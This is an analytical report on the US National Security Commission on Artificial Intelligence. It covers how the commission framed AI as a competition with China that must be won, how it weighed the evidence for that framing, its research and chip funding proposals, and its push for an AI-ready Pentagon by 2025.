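# The National Security Commission on AI and the Framing of AI as Military Competition with China

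## What were the commission and its successor, and what did they start from?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a temporary US federal body of 15 members. Congress created it in August 2018 to advise the president and Congress on AI and national security. Its members urged the United States to win a competition in AI, above all against China. The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021, and that month its chairman, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, founded a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue the work.

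The central claim of that work, which this report calls the competition premise, is that the United States is in an AI contest with China that it must win, so any AI policy should be judged by whether it helps to win. The commission may have introduced this premise into US policy, or it may have written down what officials already believed. Congress's instructions to the commission and its members' views when they first met provide part of the answer.

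### The powers of a congressional commission

US law does not define "congressional commission." The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Commissions* (2026), uses the term for an independent body of several members that Congress establishes for a limited time, either to advise or to commemorate. The AI commission was advisory. It was formally part of the executive branch, although members of Congress chose most of its commissioners. Its $10 million in funding came from the Pentagon, but it was not part of the Pentagon.

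The commission had little legal power. In *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the commission had to carry out a review and report its findings, but could make no binding decisions. The judge found no sign that it could subpoena witnesses, unlike the federal board that oversees safety at defence nuclear sites. But it had access to agencies and members of Congress, who gave it more than 100 briefings in its first months. It could also send draft legislation to the same committees whose leaders had picked its members.

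### What Congress asked for

The commission's mandate comes from Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019. The NDAA is the yearly US defence law, and legislators routinely attach other security measures to it. President Trump signed the 2019 act on 13 August 2018, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) reported. Section 1051 required the commissioners to consider how the United States could "advance the development of artificial intelligence" and related fields, such as machine learning, to meet the country's security and defence needs.

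Congress added ten matters for the review, listed in full on early slides that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (2020) later released. The first five are US competitiveness in AI, including public-private partnerships and investment; the means of keeping a technological advantage; trends in international cooperation and competitiveness, including foreign investment; ways to encourage basic and advanced research; and incentives to train and recruit talent. The risks of military AI, American and foreign, come only sixth. That item includes the laws of war and "escalation dynamics", the ways in which a crisis can grow beyond what either side intended. The seventh item is ethics, the eighth is data standards and the sharing of training data, and the ninth is the evolution of AI and "appropriate mechanisms for managing" it. The tenth is anything else the commissioners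 judged relevant to the common defence.

The list did not direct the commission to consider whether the United States should compete in AI, or whether some arrangement other than American advantage might leave it safer. The order of items in a statute is weak evidence of what legislators cared about most, and a commissioner who thought a race dangerous could have raised the point under escalation, the management of the technology, or the catch-all at the end. But the overriding duty was to find ways to advance American AI, and a recommendation to slow down would have fitted that duty poorly. Congress made competition part of the assignment, but the list does not mention China.

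Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican whom the American Institute of Physics (AIP) identified as the key lawmaker behind the commission, introduced the first draft of the bill on 20 March 2018. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018) already put competitiveness at the top. It provided for only 11 members, all chosen by the secretary of defence and the leaders of the two armed services committees. It also contained an item on protecting the privacy and security of data, which the final law replaced with the item on managing AI as it evolves.

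The commission described its task in stronger terms than the statute did. In a letter in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, described the mission from Congress as maintaining the country's "advantage" in AI, which is the second of the ten matters rather than the main duty. The commissioners wrote in their *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that the commission had been determined from the start to speed up American efforts "to win the AI competition", though the word "win" does not appear in the duty or the ten matters. Legislators do not seem to have objected. At a September 2020 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), Schmidt recalled a member's question about why the country did not simply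 set a goal of leading and winning sooner, and said he completely agreed.

### What "AI" meant

Congress defined artificial intelligence broadly, including systems that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring humanlike perception or planning, systems designed to think or act like a person, and software agents that pursue goals. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine read the definition as broad enough to cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual tasks people can.

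The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Interim Report* (2019) defines AI as the ability of a computer system to solve problems and perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence. The commissioners mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), noted that experts disagreed widely about when it might arrive, and set it aside in favour of "narrow" AI, systems that do particular jobs such as recognising images. The competition premise therefore began as a claim about narrow AI, and the commission's successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), extended it to AGI in January 2025.

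The interim report also describes AI as a dual-use technology, one with both military and civilian uses, but calls that description too simple. The commissioners wrote that AI was a general-purpose technology with effects across commerce, health, finance, government and war. This matters for any comparison with an arms race. AI was "not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project", they wrote. Private companies led in AI and the underlying algorithms were publicly available, whereas governments built and owned the first nuclear weapons.

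### The fifteen commissioners

The chairmen and senior minority members of six congressional committees made twelve of the appointments. Republicans made six of these and Democrats six. The Defense Department made two more appointments and the Commerce Department one. The trade publication Inside Defense identified the official who made each appointment.

| Commissioner | Post or background | Appointed by |
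|---|---|---|
| Eric Schmidt (chairman) | Former chief executive of Google, adviser to its parent Alphabet | Rep. Mac Thornberry (R) |
| Robert Work (vice chairman) | Former deputy secretary of defence | Sen. Jack Reed (D) |
| Safra Catz | Chief executive, Oracle | Rep. Devin Nunes (R) |
| Steve Chien | AI researcher, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory | Rep. Adam Schiff (D) |
| Mignon Clyburn | Former member, Federal Communications Commission | Rep. Frank Pallone (D) |
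| Chris Darby | Head of In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed venture fund | Sen. Mark Warner (D) |
| Kenneth Ford | Head of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition | Sen. Bill Nelson (D) |
| José-Marie Griffiths | President, Dakota State University | Sen. John Thune (R) |
| Eric Horvitz | Director, Microsoft Research Labs | Rep. Adam Smith (D) |
| Andy Jassy | Chief executive, Amazon Web Services | Rep. Greg Walden (R) |
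| Gilman Louie | Venture capitalist, founder of In-Q-Tel | Commerce Department |
| William Mark | Head of computing research, SRI International | Defense Department |
| Jason Matheny | Former head of the intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA | Sen. Richard Burr (R) |
| Katharina McFarland | Former assistant secretary of the Army for acquisition | Sen. Jim Inhofe (R) |
| Andrew Moore | Head of Google Cloud AI | Defense Department |

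Warner had first chosen a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve. The group had strong expertise in computing, venture capital and military procurement. Five of the fifteen members held or had held senior posts at Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Oracle, companies with a commercial stake in AI. The commission's list of members includes no China scholar and no career diplomat. One member, Matheny, had a background in catastrophic risk from his work on threats to human survival at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

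### From August 2018 to October 2021

- 13 August 2018: Section 1051 becomes law.
- 11 March 2019: the commission holds its first meeting, in Washington. Stefanik, Heinrich and Representative Jerry McNerney attend and set out what they expect.
- July 2019: the commission holds a plenary meeting and issues its initial report, both among the exhibits that EPIC (2020), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, later filed in court.
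- November 2019: the first interim report appears.
- December 2019: Congress extends the commission's life by a year, from October 2020 to October 2021.
- March 2020: the commission begins to issue quarterly recommendations instead of waiting for its final report.
- October 2020: the second interim report appears.
- March 2021: the commission publishes its final report, which the commission's own preface presents as "a strategy for winning the AI era".
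- October 2021: the commission dissolves and Schmidt founds SCSP.

EPIC, a privacy group, sued the commission in September 2019 because it would not hand over records. By EPIC's count, the commission had held at least 13 closed meetings without publishing agendas or minutes. In 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the commission had to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 it ruled that the commission also had to follow the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings. Both rulings came after the first interim report, so the commissioners had already reached their opening judgements about China by the time the court required them to deliberate in public. They were more open afterwards, and by March 2021 they had held five public plenary sessions and released more than 2,500 pages.

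### The rivalry before the commission

The Pentagon had tied AI to competition with China and Russia several years earlier, and the official most responsible was Robert Work. As deputy secretary of defence, he led the "Third Offset Strategy" from 2014. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technological lead that makes up for an opponent's strengths. The first was nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second was precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. By 2014 Russia and China were building their own precision missiles and stealth aircraft, and Work wanted a new lead. DSIAC's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), from a Defense Department information centre, quotes him as saying that the strategy "basically hypothesizes" that advances in AI and autonomous systems will open a new era of people and machines fighting in teams.

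The hypothesis had funding, which Breaking Defense, a trade outlet, reported as up to $15 billion for experiments in 2017. According to the same article, Work's main worry was that the advantage would not last, because commercial firms were driving the progress, software crosses borders easily, and Russia and China could exploit the same technology. His warning already contained the later argument that America must keep advancing to stay ahead.

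In April 2017 Work set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. Google did part of the work. In the spring of 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter objecting to its part in "the business of war", and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The protest exposed a problem for the Pentagon, because many of the best AI engineers worked for companies that could decline its business. This helps to explain why the 2019 interim report calls for a "shared sense of responsibility" between company leaders and officials, although the protest did not prompt the commission itself, since Stefanik had introduced her bill before the letter became public.

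National strategy was moving in the same direction. The National Security Strategy of December 2017 presented China and Russia as challengers to American power. The National Defense Strategy of January 2018 ranked competition between states above terrorism as the country's main security concern and listed AI among the technologies that would decide future wars. The view that rivalry with China and Russia is the main security problem and should guide other policies is called great-power competition.

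Events in AI gave the outlook a focus. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, years earlier than many researchers had expected. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie. Two months later China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American commentators linked these events, describing AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", a shock like the one the first Soviet satellite gave the United States in 1957. An American-owned company had won the matches, so the American alarm was partly a reaction to China's response.

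By the summer of 2018 the Pentagon had also created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to speed AI into military use, and Section 238 of the same defence act required a strategic plan for doing so. *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), read the act's AI provisions as a sign of awareness of competition with China. CNAS was not a detached observer, since Work was a senior fellow there, but Inside Defense likewise reported that the panel was taking shape as officials worried about China surpassing the United States.

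The commission's early papers show that its leaders already held the premise of competition with China when they began. Talking points from the weeks after the first meeting quote Work on "a competitor like China that is all-in" and say the working groups were to find the steps needed to keep the United States ahead of its nearest competitors. A slide of proposed working groups puts treaties, arms control and international bodies under the heading "Ensuring International Competitiveness in AI", in the same short list as export controls and immigration. The commission did not invent the competition premise, but it could still have sharpened it, spread it or made it harder to question. Each of those claims needs its own evidence.

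## What did the commission argue about China, and how did the argument change from 2019 to 2021?

The commissioners already saw AI as a contest with China when they first met in March 2019. Over the next two years they made the case in four long texts: interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, a draft final report in January 2021 and the final report in March 2021. The goal they set for the United States hardened from keeping a lead to winning, but their evidence about China changed much less.

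### From "strategic competition" to "we must win"

In its first interim report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence said it believed "we are in a strategic competition", with AI at the centre, and called China "our most serious strategic competitor". The commissioners wanted the United States to preserve its advantages and extend its technological edge. They also described a time of uncertainty and set out the disagreements they had heard among defence experts, technology workers and universities. They said they were not yet ready to put dollar figures on their priorities.

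Within months, the commissioners were writing about winning. They did so in their quarterly recommendations of March 2020, and in October Schmidt and Work made it the theme of their letter at the front of NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020). Their "one big idea" was that whoever came out ahead in AI would be well placed to win "a much larger game". They asked for "a winning strategy" and wrote of a "fierce contest between authoritarianism and democracy". They also wrote of "great power rivalry", which almost certainly meant rivalry with China, though the letter did not name the country.

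Schmidt and Work justified their urgency by citing a program that wrote paragraphs like a person's, and tests in which AI defeated an experienced pilot in a simulated dogfight and helped shoot down a cruise missile. The US military ran the missile test, and the dogfight demonstration was also American. These examples were good reasons to think that AI was advancing quickly, but they were no evidence that China was catching up.

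By January 2021, NSCAI had titled the second half of its *Draft Final Report* (2021) "Winning the Technology Competition". In that half, the commissioners told the government to "embrace the AI competition and organize to win it". Both phrases stayed in the final report. Schmidt and Work, in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, put it most strongly: "we must win the AI competition that is intensifying strategic competition with China." They applied this to only part of AI. In the sentence before, they wrote that the United States should "race together with partners" towards goals that help everyone, such as new vaccines.

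The commissioners' description of China also became sharper between the January draft and the March final report. In the draft's opening pages, they wrote that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to challenge American leadership. In the final report's executive summary, they wrote that the same might, talent, and ambition could let it "surpass" the United States within ten years. They had already made this forecast elsewhere in the draft, and they moved it to the front in the final report.

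The commissioners' opinions probably changed less than their wording. Work was already calling China "all-in" in the spring of 2019, and the commissioners later wrote that they had meant to help the United States win from the start. The interim report also had a different purpose, because in 2019 they were still collecting views and needed the goodwill of universities and technology companies. In 2021 they were asking Congress for money. Inside Defense observed that the final report covered a broad range of subjects but approached most of them "through the lens of competition with China".

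### The final argument in four steps

The case for winning is spread over the executive summary, the chairmen's letter and the ninth of the final report's 16 chapters. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power.
2. China intends to lead the world in AI and could overtake the United States within ten years.
3. China's government would use its lead for repression at home and coercion abroad.
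4. The US government must therefore organise to win.

The January draft has the fullest footnotes of these texts, so it is the best place to see what the commissioners relied on.

### AI as the source of national power

The commissioners supported this step mainly by reasoning. In 2019 they argued that world leadership goes to the nation with the strongest economic base, that this base depends on innovation, and that innovation will depend on AI. In 2021 they repeated the opening of that argument almost word for word and added many examples of AI at work, from drug discovery to traffic control, along with Thomas Edison's remark that electricity would "reorganize the life of the world".

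All of this supports the view that AI will matter a great deal. To show that a country must win a contest over AI, the commission also needed a reason to think that the leader would gain lasting power over whoever comes second. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* asserts that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages". The draft describes one way this could happen. A company with more users collects more data, which improves its algorithms, which attracts more users, until a few companies dominate. The commissioners argued that if those companies were Chinese, China would control the platforms other countries depend on.

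That is a reasonable account of search engines and online shops, but the commissioners had given reasons to doubt that it applied to AI in general. In 2019 they wrote that data would have "diminishing returns" as algorithms improved, and that it helps only with particular applications. China's records of its own consumers, for example, might give it no wider advantage. They also wrote repeatedly that AI tools were spreading fast and that many were free. In the draft they went further and predicted that the main difference between states would be less in the quality of their AI than in how they used it. If so, a lead in quality matters less than the language of winning implies.

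The commissioners gradually abandoned their original comparison of AI to electricity. In 2019 they wrote that AI "is really a general purpose technology", like electricity. In January 2021 they called it "a very different kind of general purpose technology", and by March they said it was "not even comparable" to one. Electricity was an awkward precedent for a contest, since every rich country got it and none can be said to have won. But the commissioners did not replace it with a case in which leadership in one broad technology had settled the balance of power.

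The commissioners had even less evidence for the military half of the claim in 2019, when they acknowledged that national security uses of AI "mostly reside in the realm of theory and possibility". By 2021 they could cite Azerbaijan's use of Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions against Armenia. That example showed that a small state could buy such weapons, which suggests that military AI spreads easily.

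### China's ambition and its chances

China's ambition is the best documented part of the argument. The commissioners cited a full translation of the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which is good evidence of what the government wanted. Whether China could succeed is a separate question, on which the commissioners offered five main kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What the commissioners reported | How well it supports the forecast |
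|---|---|---|
| Research spending | China's total spending on research and development rose 30-fold from 1991 to 2015 and would pass America's within ten years | Weakly: it covers all research, not AI, and starts from a low base |
| Most-cited papers | Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the top 10% of AI papers in about a year, and in the top 1% by 2025 | Fairly well for research, but it is a projection and leaves out products |
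| Conference papers | In 2019 China had the most submitted and accepted papers at a long-running AI conference | Weakly: it is a count from one conference |
| Company scale | Chinese firms were "poised to become leaders in applied AI" and might soon eclipse American rivals in global reach | Partly: the firms were very large, but mostly at home |
| Rankings | Leading indexes put the United States ahead, with the gap closing | Poorly: they support an American lead |

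The commissioners should have given more attention to the indexes that rank countries on AI. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, the ninth chapter of NSCAI's final report, acknowledges that the leading indexes "generally place the United States ahead of China", but immediately adds that "the gap is closing quickly" and that China has "a reasonable chance of overtaking" the United States within the decade. In the draft, a footnote cites four sources for the American lead, including an index from the news company Tortoise and two studies of where AI researchers work. The claim that the gap is closing has no footnote of its own.

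The forecast that China could overtake the United States cites three sources in a footnote. One is a news story with a headline that puts the United States ahead for now. Another is a magazine article on the forecast about cited papers from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The third is *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, an August 2020 paper that Schmidt wrote with the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. So the only independent quantitative support for the forecast was about academic papers.

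Schmidt and Allison's paper is also the draft's only source for the claim that China had already caught up in some areas. The wording of this claim became stronger. In January the commissioners wrote that China was an AI peer "in some areas of research and applications". In the chairmen's letter two months later it was "an AI peer in many areas". A member of Congress who read Schmidt's paper and then the commission's report would have found the same judgement in both, with little new evidence in the second. The claim may still have been correct, and there is nothing wrong with a chairman citing his own research.

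The commissioners had also collected figures showing an American lead. In 2019 they reported that the United States was home to three-quarters of the world's top 100 AI startups. It had more than 2,000 AI startups, twice as many as its nearest competitor, and about half of the world's private AI companies worth over a billion dollars. Around 80 per cent of the foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in America stayed there. The commissioners noted that the lead was even larger when each side's allies and partners were included, and they warned against overstating the advantages of authoritarian governments.

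The evidence suggests that in 2021 China was a strong and fast-rising second to the United States in AI, and might soon match it in published research. The commissioners' forecast of overall Chinese leadership went beyond this evidence, though they hedged it with "could", "reasonable chance" and "if current trends do not change". The day after the commission approved the report, Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021) presented this possibility as a prediction in its headline.

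### How China's government would use a lead

Chapter 9 lists China's achievements in AI, including its research papers, venture capital and laboratories abroad. The commissioners wrote that "none of this would concern us" on security grounds if China did not have an authoritarian government that threatens American interests. Their security case therefore depends heavily on what that government would do. Schmidt and Work called the AI competition "a values competition" for the same reason.

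The evidence of repression inside China is strong. The draft describes AI surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China, and cites leaked Chinese government manuals on mass internment and algorithmic arrest that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had published. The commissioners reported in 2019 that at least 74 other countries also used surveillance technology, many of them liberal democracies, and argued that laws and oversight set the democracies' use apart from China's.

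The claim about coercion abroad has less support. The commissioners argued that Chinese law makes it "all but impossible" for a company to keep its data from the authorities, and that China was paying for digital infrastructure on several continents. They concluded that control of foreign networks and platforms would give China more power to "coerce, propagandize, and shape the world". This is plausible, but they offered no case to support it in which China had already used a foreign platform this way.

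The remedy the commissioners proposed would also not fully address the harm they documented best, China's surveillance of the Uyghurs. China was already carrying out that surveillance while most indexes put it behind in AI, so an American victory would not by itself end it. A victory could help limit the spread of such systems to other countries through better alternatives and technical standards that protect privacy, both of which the commissioners recommended.

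### From a threat to a contest that must be won

These arguments do not establish that the United States must win. It could aim to stay roughly level with China, or to protect itself well and seek agreed limits on the most dangerous uses. The commissioners did not set out such alternatives and argue against them in chapter 9. They discussed cooperation with China as part of a plan for winning, and listed continued cooperation and White House leadership as the two "prerequisites for winning the AI competition".

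They also did not define winning. The final report calls for the United States to win the AI era, the technology competition, the competition for talent and the competitions in related technologies. The closest it comes to a definition is the national technology strategy's stated goal of "long-term, overall U.S. leadership in technology". Leadership is relative, and a country can lose it at any time. Officials would have no measurement or date for deciding that the contest was over, so the argument for spending more and moving faster would always apply.

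The commission gave much better evidence for "organize" than for "win". It showed in detail that the government was neglecting AI research. Federal funding for research and development had fallen from a peak of more than 2 per cent of national income to 0.7 per cent in 2018. Over five years, federal support for computer science had grown by 12.7 per cent, while the number of tenure-track posts in the field had grown by 118 per cent. The National Science Foundation, which funds most academic computer science, would have needed to double its budget for basic AI research just to support the best proposals it received. Visa rules for skilled workers had tightened when the country needed more such workers.

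Most of these facts would have been reasons to act even if China had no AI industry, but the rivalry made them urgent. In the draft, the commissioners wrote that the US government had a long history of huge investments "when it is challenged", and that a declared competitor like China created such a moment. They may have been right about the politics, but as a result Congress received a sound case for research funding tied to a less certain claim about a race.

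### The civilian programme and its price

The commissioners asked for $40 billion for AI research. Schmidt and Work called this "a modest down payment" and expected total federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the following years. They compared the spending with the interstate highways, for which Congress in 1956 had committed the equivalent of $96 billion, and dismissed "abstract criticism of industrial policy".

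The $40 billion matches the sum of two yearly budgets, $32 billion for non-defence AI research in 2026 and $8 billion for the Defense Department, so it is not a single grant for civilian science. AIP reported that the military figure was to rise from about $1.5 billion. NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* shows the civilian figure doubling every year and lists separate sums for a new science agency, the National Technology Foundation.

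| Fiscal year | Non-defence AI research | National Technology Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $20 billion |

The foundation would have handled part of the AI money, and the rest would have gone to existing agencies such as the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy. In 2023 and 2024 the foundation's budget would have exceeded the whole sum for AI research, so the commissioners must have expected it to pay for other technologies too. The plan would also have tripled the number of national AI research institutes and created a shared national infrastructure of computing power and data, which would let universities and small companies do work that only large firms could afford.

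For 2020, the White House requested $973 million for non-defence AI research, about 3% of the commission's target for 2026. In fiscal 2025, the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on such research, about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had recommended for that year, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

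For computer chips, Schmidt and Work asked for "perhaps $35 billion". The funding table has six items that come to $34 billion:

- $15 billion in grants for factories, at about $3 billion per project
- $5 billion for a chip research programme at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA
- $5 billion for advanced packaging, the work of joining chips into a finished component
- $4.5 billion for semiconductor research at the Department of Energy
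- $2.5 billion for semiconductor research at the National Science Foundation
- $2 billion for a national semiconductor technology centre

The commission's argument about chips was more concrete than its argument about AI as a whole. The United States no longer made the most advanced chips. Schmidt and Work wrote that a single plant 110 miles across the water from China (they meant Taiwan) made the vast majority of them. A blockade or a war could cut off the supply, no matter which country was ahead in AI research. The commissioners also wanted the United States to stay "at least two generations ahead of China" in chips. They wanted it and its allies to coordinate export controls (legal limits on sales abroad) on the machines that make advanced chips.

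The commissioners proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House to run the whole effort, having first called for a similar body in October 2020. The vice president would chair it, and a new assistant to the president would manage it day to day. At that time, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy each handled part of technology policy, and only the president or vice president could settle disputes between them. The new council would have settled those disputes and written a national technology strategy. At $2 million a year, it was one of the cheapest items in the plan.

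The commission's other large concern was a shortage of skilled people. Schmidt and Work called the shortage within the government its "most conspicuous AI deficit". For the country as a whole, the commission recommended spending $8.2 billion on a new education act, modelled on the one Congress passed after Sputnik. It also recommended making visas and green cards easier for skilled immigrants to get.

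### The limits that the commission set on the contest

Later advocates of a race with China tended to repeat the commission's call to win but leave out its conditions, the most important of which concerned trade and research. The commissioners rejected the comparison with the space race, in which the two sides had little to do with each other, because American and Chinese AI had developed together. American universities had trained many of China's leading researchers, American companies and universities relied on Chinese staff, and investors from each country owned parts of companies in the other.

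The commissioners took the dangers of ties with China seriously. In 2019 they cited Justice Department figures that more than 90 per cent of cases of economic espionage for a state between 2011 and 2018 involved China, although they found data on AI in particular hard to obtain. But they also reported a warning from industry and universities that a full break would deprive America of talent, customers and knowledge of Chinese advances, and that withholding hardware might speed up China's efforts to make its own. They concluded that the choice between keeping and cutting ties "need not be a binary one".

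By 2021 the commission called its middle course "targeted disentanglement". It said the United States should pursue this "as just one element of its overall approach", separating the two economies in a few sectors that matter for security and leaving the rest alone. The commission wrote that the country could compete "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce". Some readers took this as the main message. In the South China Morning Post, Jodi Xu Klein reported that the commission wanted Washington to compete head-on with China but not to decouple completely.

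Critics, like supporters, could overlook the limits. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* said the report had "a Cold War ring" and predicted that universities would force out scholars with even slight connections to China. The commissioners had not proposed that, but they had recommended stricter visa checks to prevent "problematic research collaborations" and did not explain how officials under pressure to win would keep those checks narrow.

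The commission also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. It was meant to find joint projects in areas such as climate change and disaster relief, and to let each side raise concerns about particular uses of AI. The commissioners valued the relationships and procedures the talks would build. They did not present the dialogue as a way to slow the competition, and they dealt with military risks separately.

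Free inquiry was one of the seven principles the commissioners agreed on in 2019. They wrote that any restrictions must be "narrowly tailored, linked to specific threats", because openness was a source of American strength. They still valued openness in 2021, but chapter 9 of that year's report lists among its unsolved problems how to keep research open while closing the "licit and illicit loopholes" that competitors exploit.

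In 2019 the commissioners said that AI was not hidden in a secret Manhattan Project. They meant that a loss of American leadership would surprise nobody after so many public warnings. They were not arguing against large government programmes. In a footnote to the draft, they cited the cost of the Manhattan Project ($27 billion in today's money) and Apollo ($121 billion) as examples of what the government can spend when challenged. In 2021 Schmidt and Work also worried that only "a few big companies and powerful states" would soon be able to afford the biggest breakthroughs. That worry is closer to the thinking behind later proposals for a national AGI project, but Schmidt and Work proposed spreading computing power and research money more widely.

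### Artificial general intelligence

The commissioners set AGI aside in 2019 because machines were "far inferior" to people at using common sense, coping with uncertainty and applying what they had learned in one task to another. They also expected work on narrow systems to be useful immediately and to help prepare the country for more capable machines.

The commission returned to general AI in its January 2021 draft, under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". It wrote that more general AI, if anyone achieved it, would have an enormous effect on the economy, society and security. It judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but gave no source. Even so, it thought the United States "should not shy away from" working towards systems with more humanlike abilities. This position was warmer than in 2019, since the commission now recommended AGI as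 a long-term research goal. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the matching part of the final report, keeps the heading and the opening contrast between the "narrow and deep competencies" of existing AI and the abilities of people.

The draft passage does not mention China or suggest that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage. When the commissioners wrote that the United States must win, they had in mind a contest over facial recognition, drones, online platforms and chips, and they expected it to last for many years.

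## What did the commission want the military to do, and how did it treat the dangers?

Part I of the final report, "Defending America in the AI Era", advises the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. The commission's main demand was that both become "AI-ready" by 2025. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* summarized the message as a choice between fielding AI quickly and risking defeat in the next big war. This describes the demand fairly, but the commissioners also warned that military AI could widen a conflict by accident, and they proposed ways to prevent this.

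### The argument from speed

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence began with threats that would have needed a response even if the United States had been far ahead of China in AI, because cheap AI tools would still have reached its enemies. In the executive summary, the commissioners described Russia, China and others using AI to improve cyber attacks and disinformation, and collecting data on individual Americans to manipulate or coerce them. They also warned that terrorists and criminals could get lethal drones and "deepfakes" (realistic fake recordings). They proposed a round-the-clock centre to counter disinformation, AI-based cyber defences and a higher priority for biosecurity.

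The case for changing the armed forces was about speed. The commissioners made it in NSCAI's *AI and Warfare*, the third chapter of the final report, and at more length in the January 2021 draft by NSCAI. It has four steps:

1. AI shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. In 2021 information generally passed from a sensor through a series of people to a ship, aircraft or gun that could fire. AI could take over some of the stages in between, and later link many sensors and weapons in a web.
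2. People cannot keep up with an enemy who fights this way. The commissioners expected AI to cut decision times "from minutes to seconds". They wrote that even the best human operator could not defend against several machines making thousands of manoeuvres a second.
3. The slower side will therefore be at a disadvantage, even if it has more troops and weapons. Success will depend more on data, networks, computing power and algorithms.
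4. Russia and China are already developing such forces, so the United States could lose its military advantage within ten years unless it adopts AI faster.

The second step is convincing for missile attacks, drone swarms and cyber attacks, where human reaction time is the limit, but less convincing for war as a whole. The commissioners wanted AI in "every facet of warfighting", including supply and office work, where it might save a lot of money but a delay of a few minutes rarely matters. The recent war they cited, between Azerbaijan and Armenia, did not test whether the side with faster AI decisions wins.

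The commissioners argued for moving quickly but carefully. In the draft they quoted the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry", and wrote that hurrying would be dangerous if it made the public lose confidence in AI. They also thought that waiting would leave the next generation to face a modern enemy with old equipment.

### What "AI-ready by 2025" required

The commission defined an AI-ready Pentagon as one whose personnel had "baseline digital literacy" and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. To get there, the Pentagon would have to:

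- build a shared digital system, with common data stores, software tools and cloud services, and make existing programmes compatible with it by 2025 where possible
- train service members to use data and to work with autonomous machines
- make wider use of newer, faster ways of purchasing, and reform a budget process that was nearly the same as in 1961
- place software teams in each combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations
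- spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research, and retire older weapons to help free up money
- set performance goals for AI readiness, and design a network linking all the armed services, by the end of 2021

The executive summary names the shortage of skilled people as the greatest obstacle to meeting the target.

The commissioners let the Pentagon set its own performance goals and did not say how many people it had to train, or how many systems it had to connect, to count as ready. This makes it hard to say definitively whether the Pentagon has met the target, but government auditors have tracked several parts of it.

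### How far the Pentagon got

By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had an AI strategy and some shared tools, but it had not finished identifying its AI workers or deciding what each office was responsible for. Much of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) made seven recommendations about the Pentagon's AI plans, and the Pentagon has since carried out six. It published a new strategy in 2023, agreed on common terms and drew up a plan for listing its AI projects. It also replaced the Joint Common Foundation with other tools. The commission's draft had described the Foundation, a shared development platform, as the start of the new digital system. The seventh recommendation was to define who does what in AI across the services. In August 2026, officials were still working on this and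 expected to finish by April 2027.

Progress on staffing was slower. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the commission's warning about talent and its 2025 target. The auditors found that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people it would need. All three recommendations were still open in September 2025, though the Pentagon had partly addressed one. It planned to label AI jobs in its personnel records by September 2026 and said it needed more money to complete the work.

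The Pentagon's inspector general also found problems. Smith reported delays in the plan that the department's AI office was meant to produce (*CDAO AI Implementation Plan Called Into Question by DOD OIG*, 2024). In June 2026 the inspector general opened a new review of how the department had handled earlier advice (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026).

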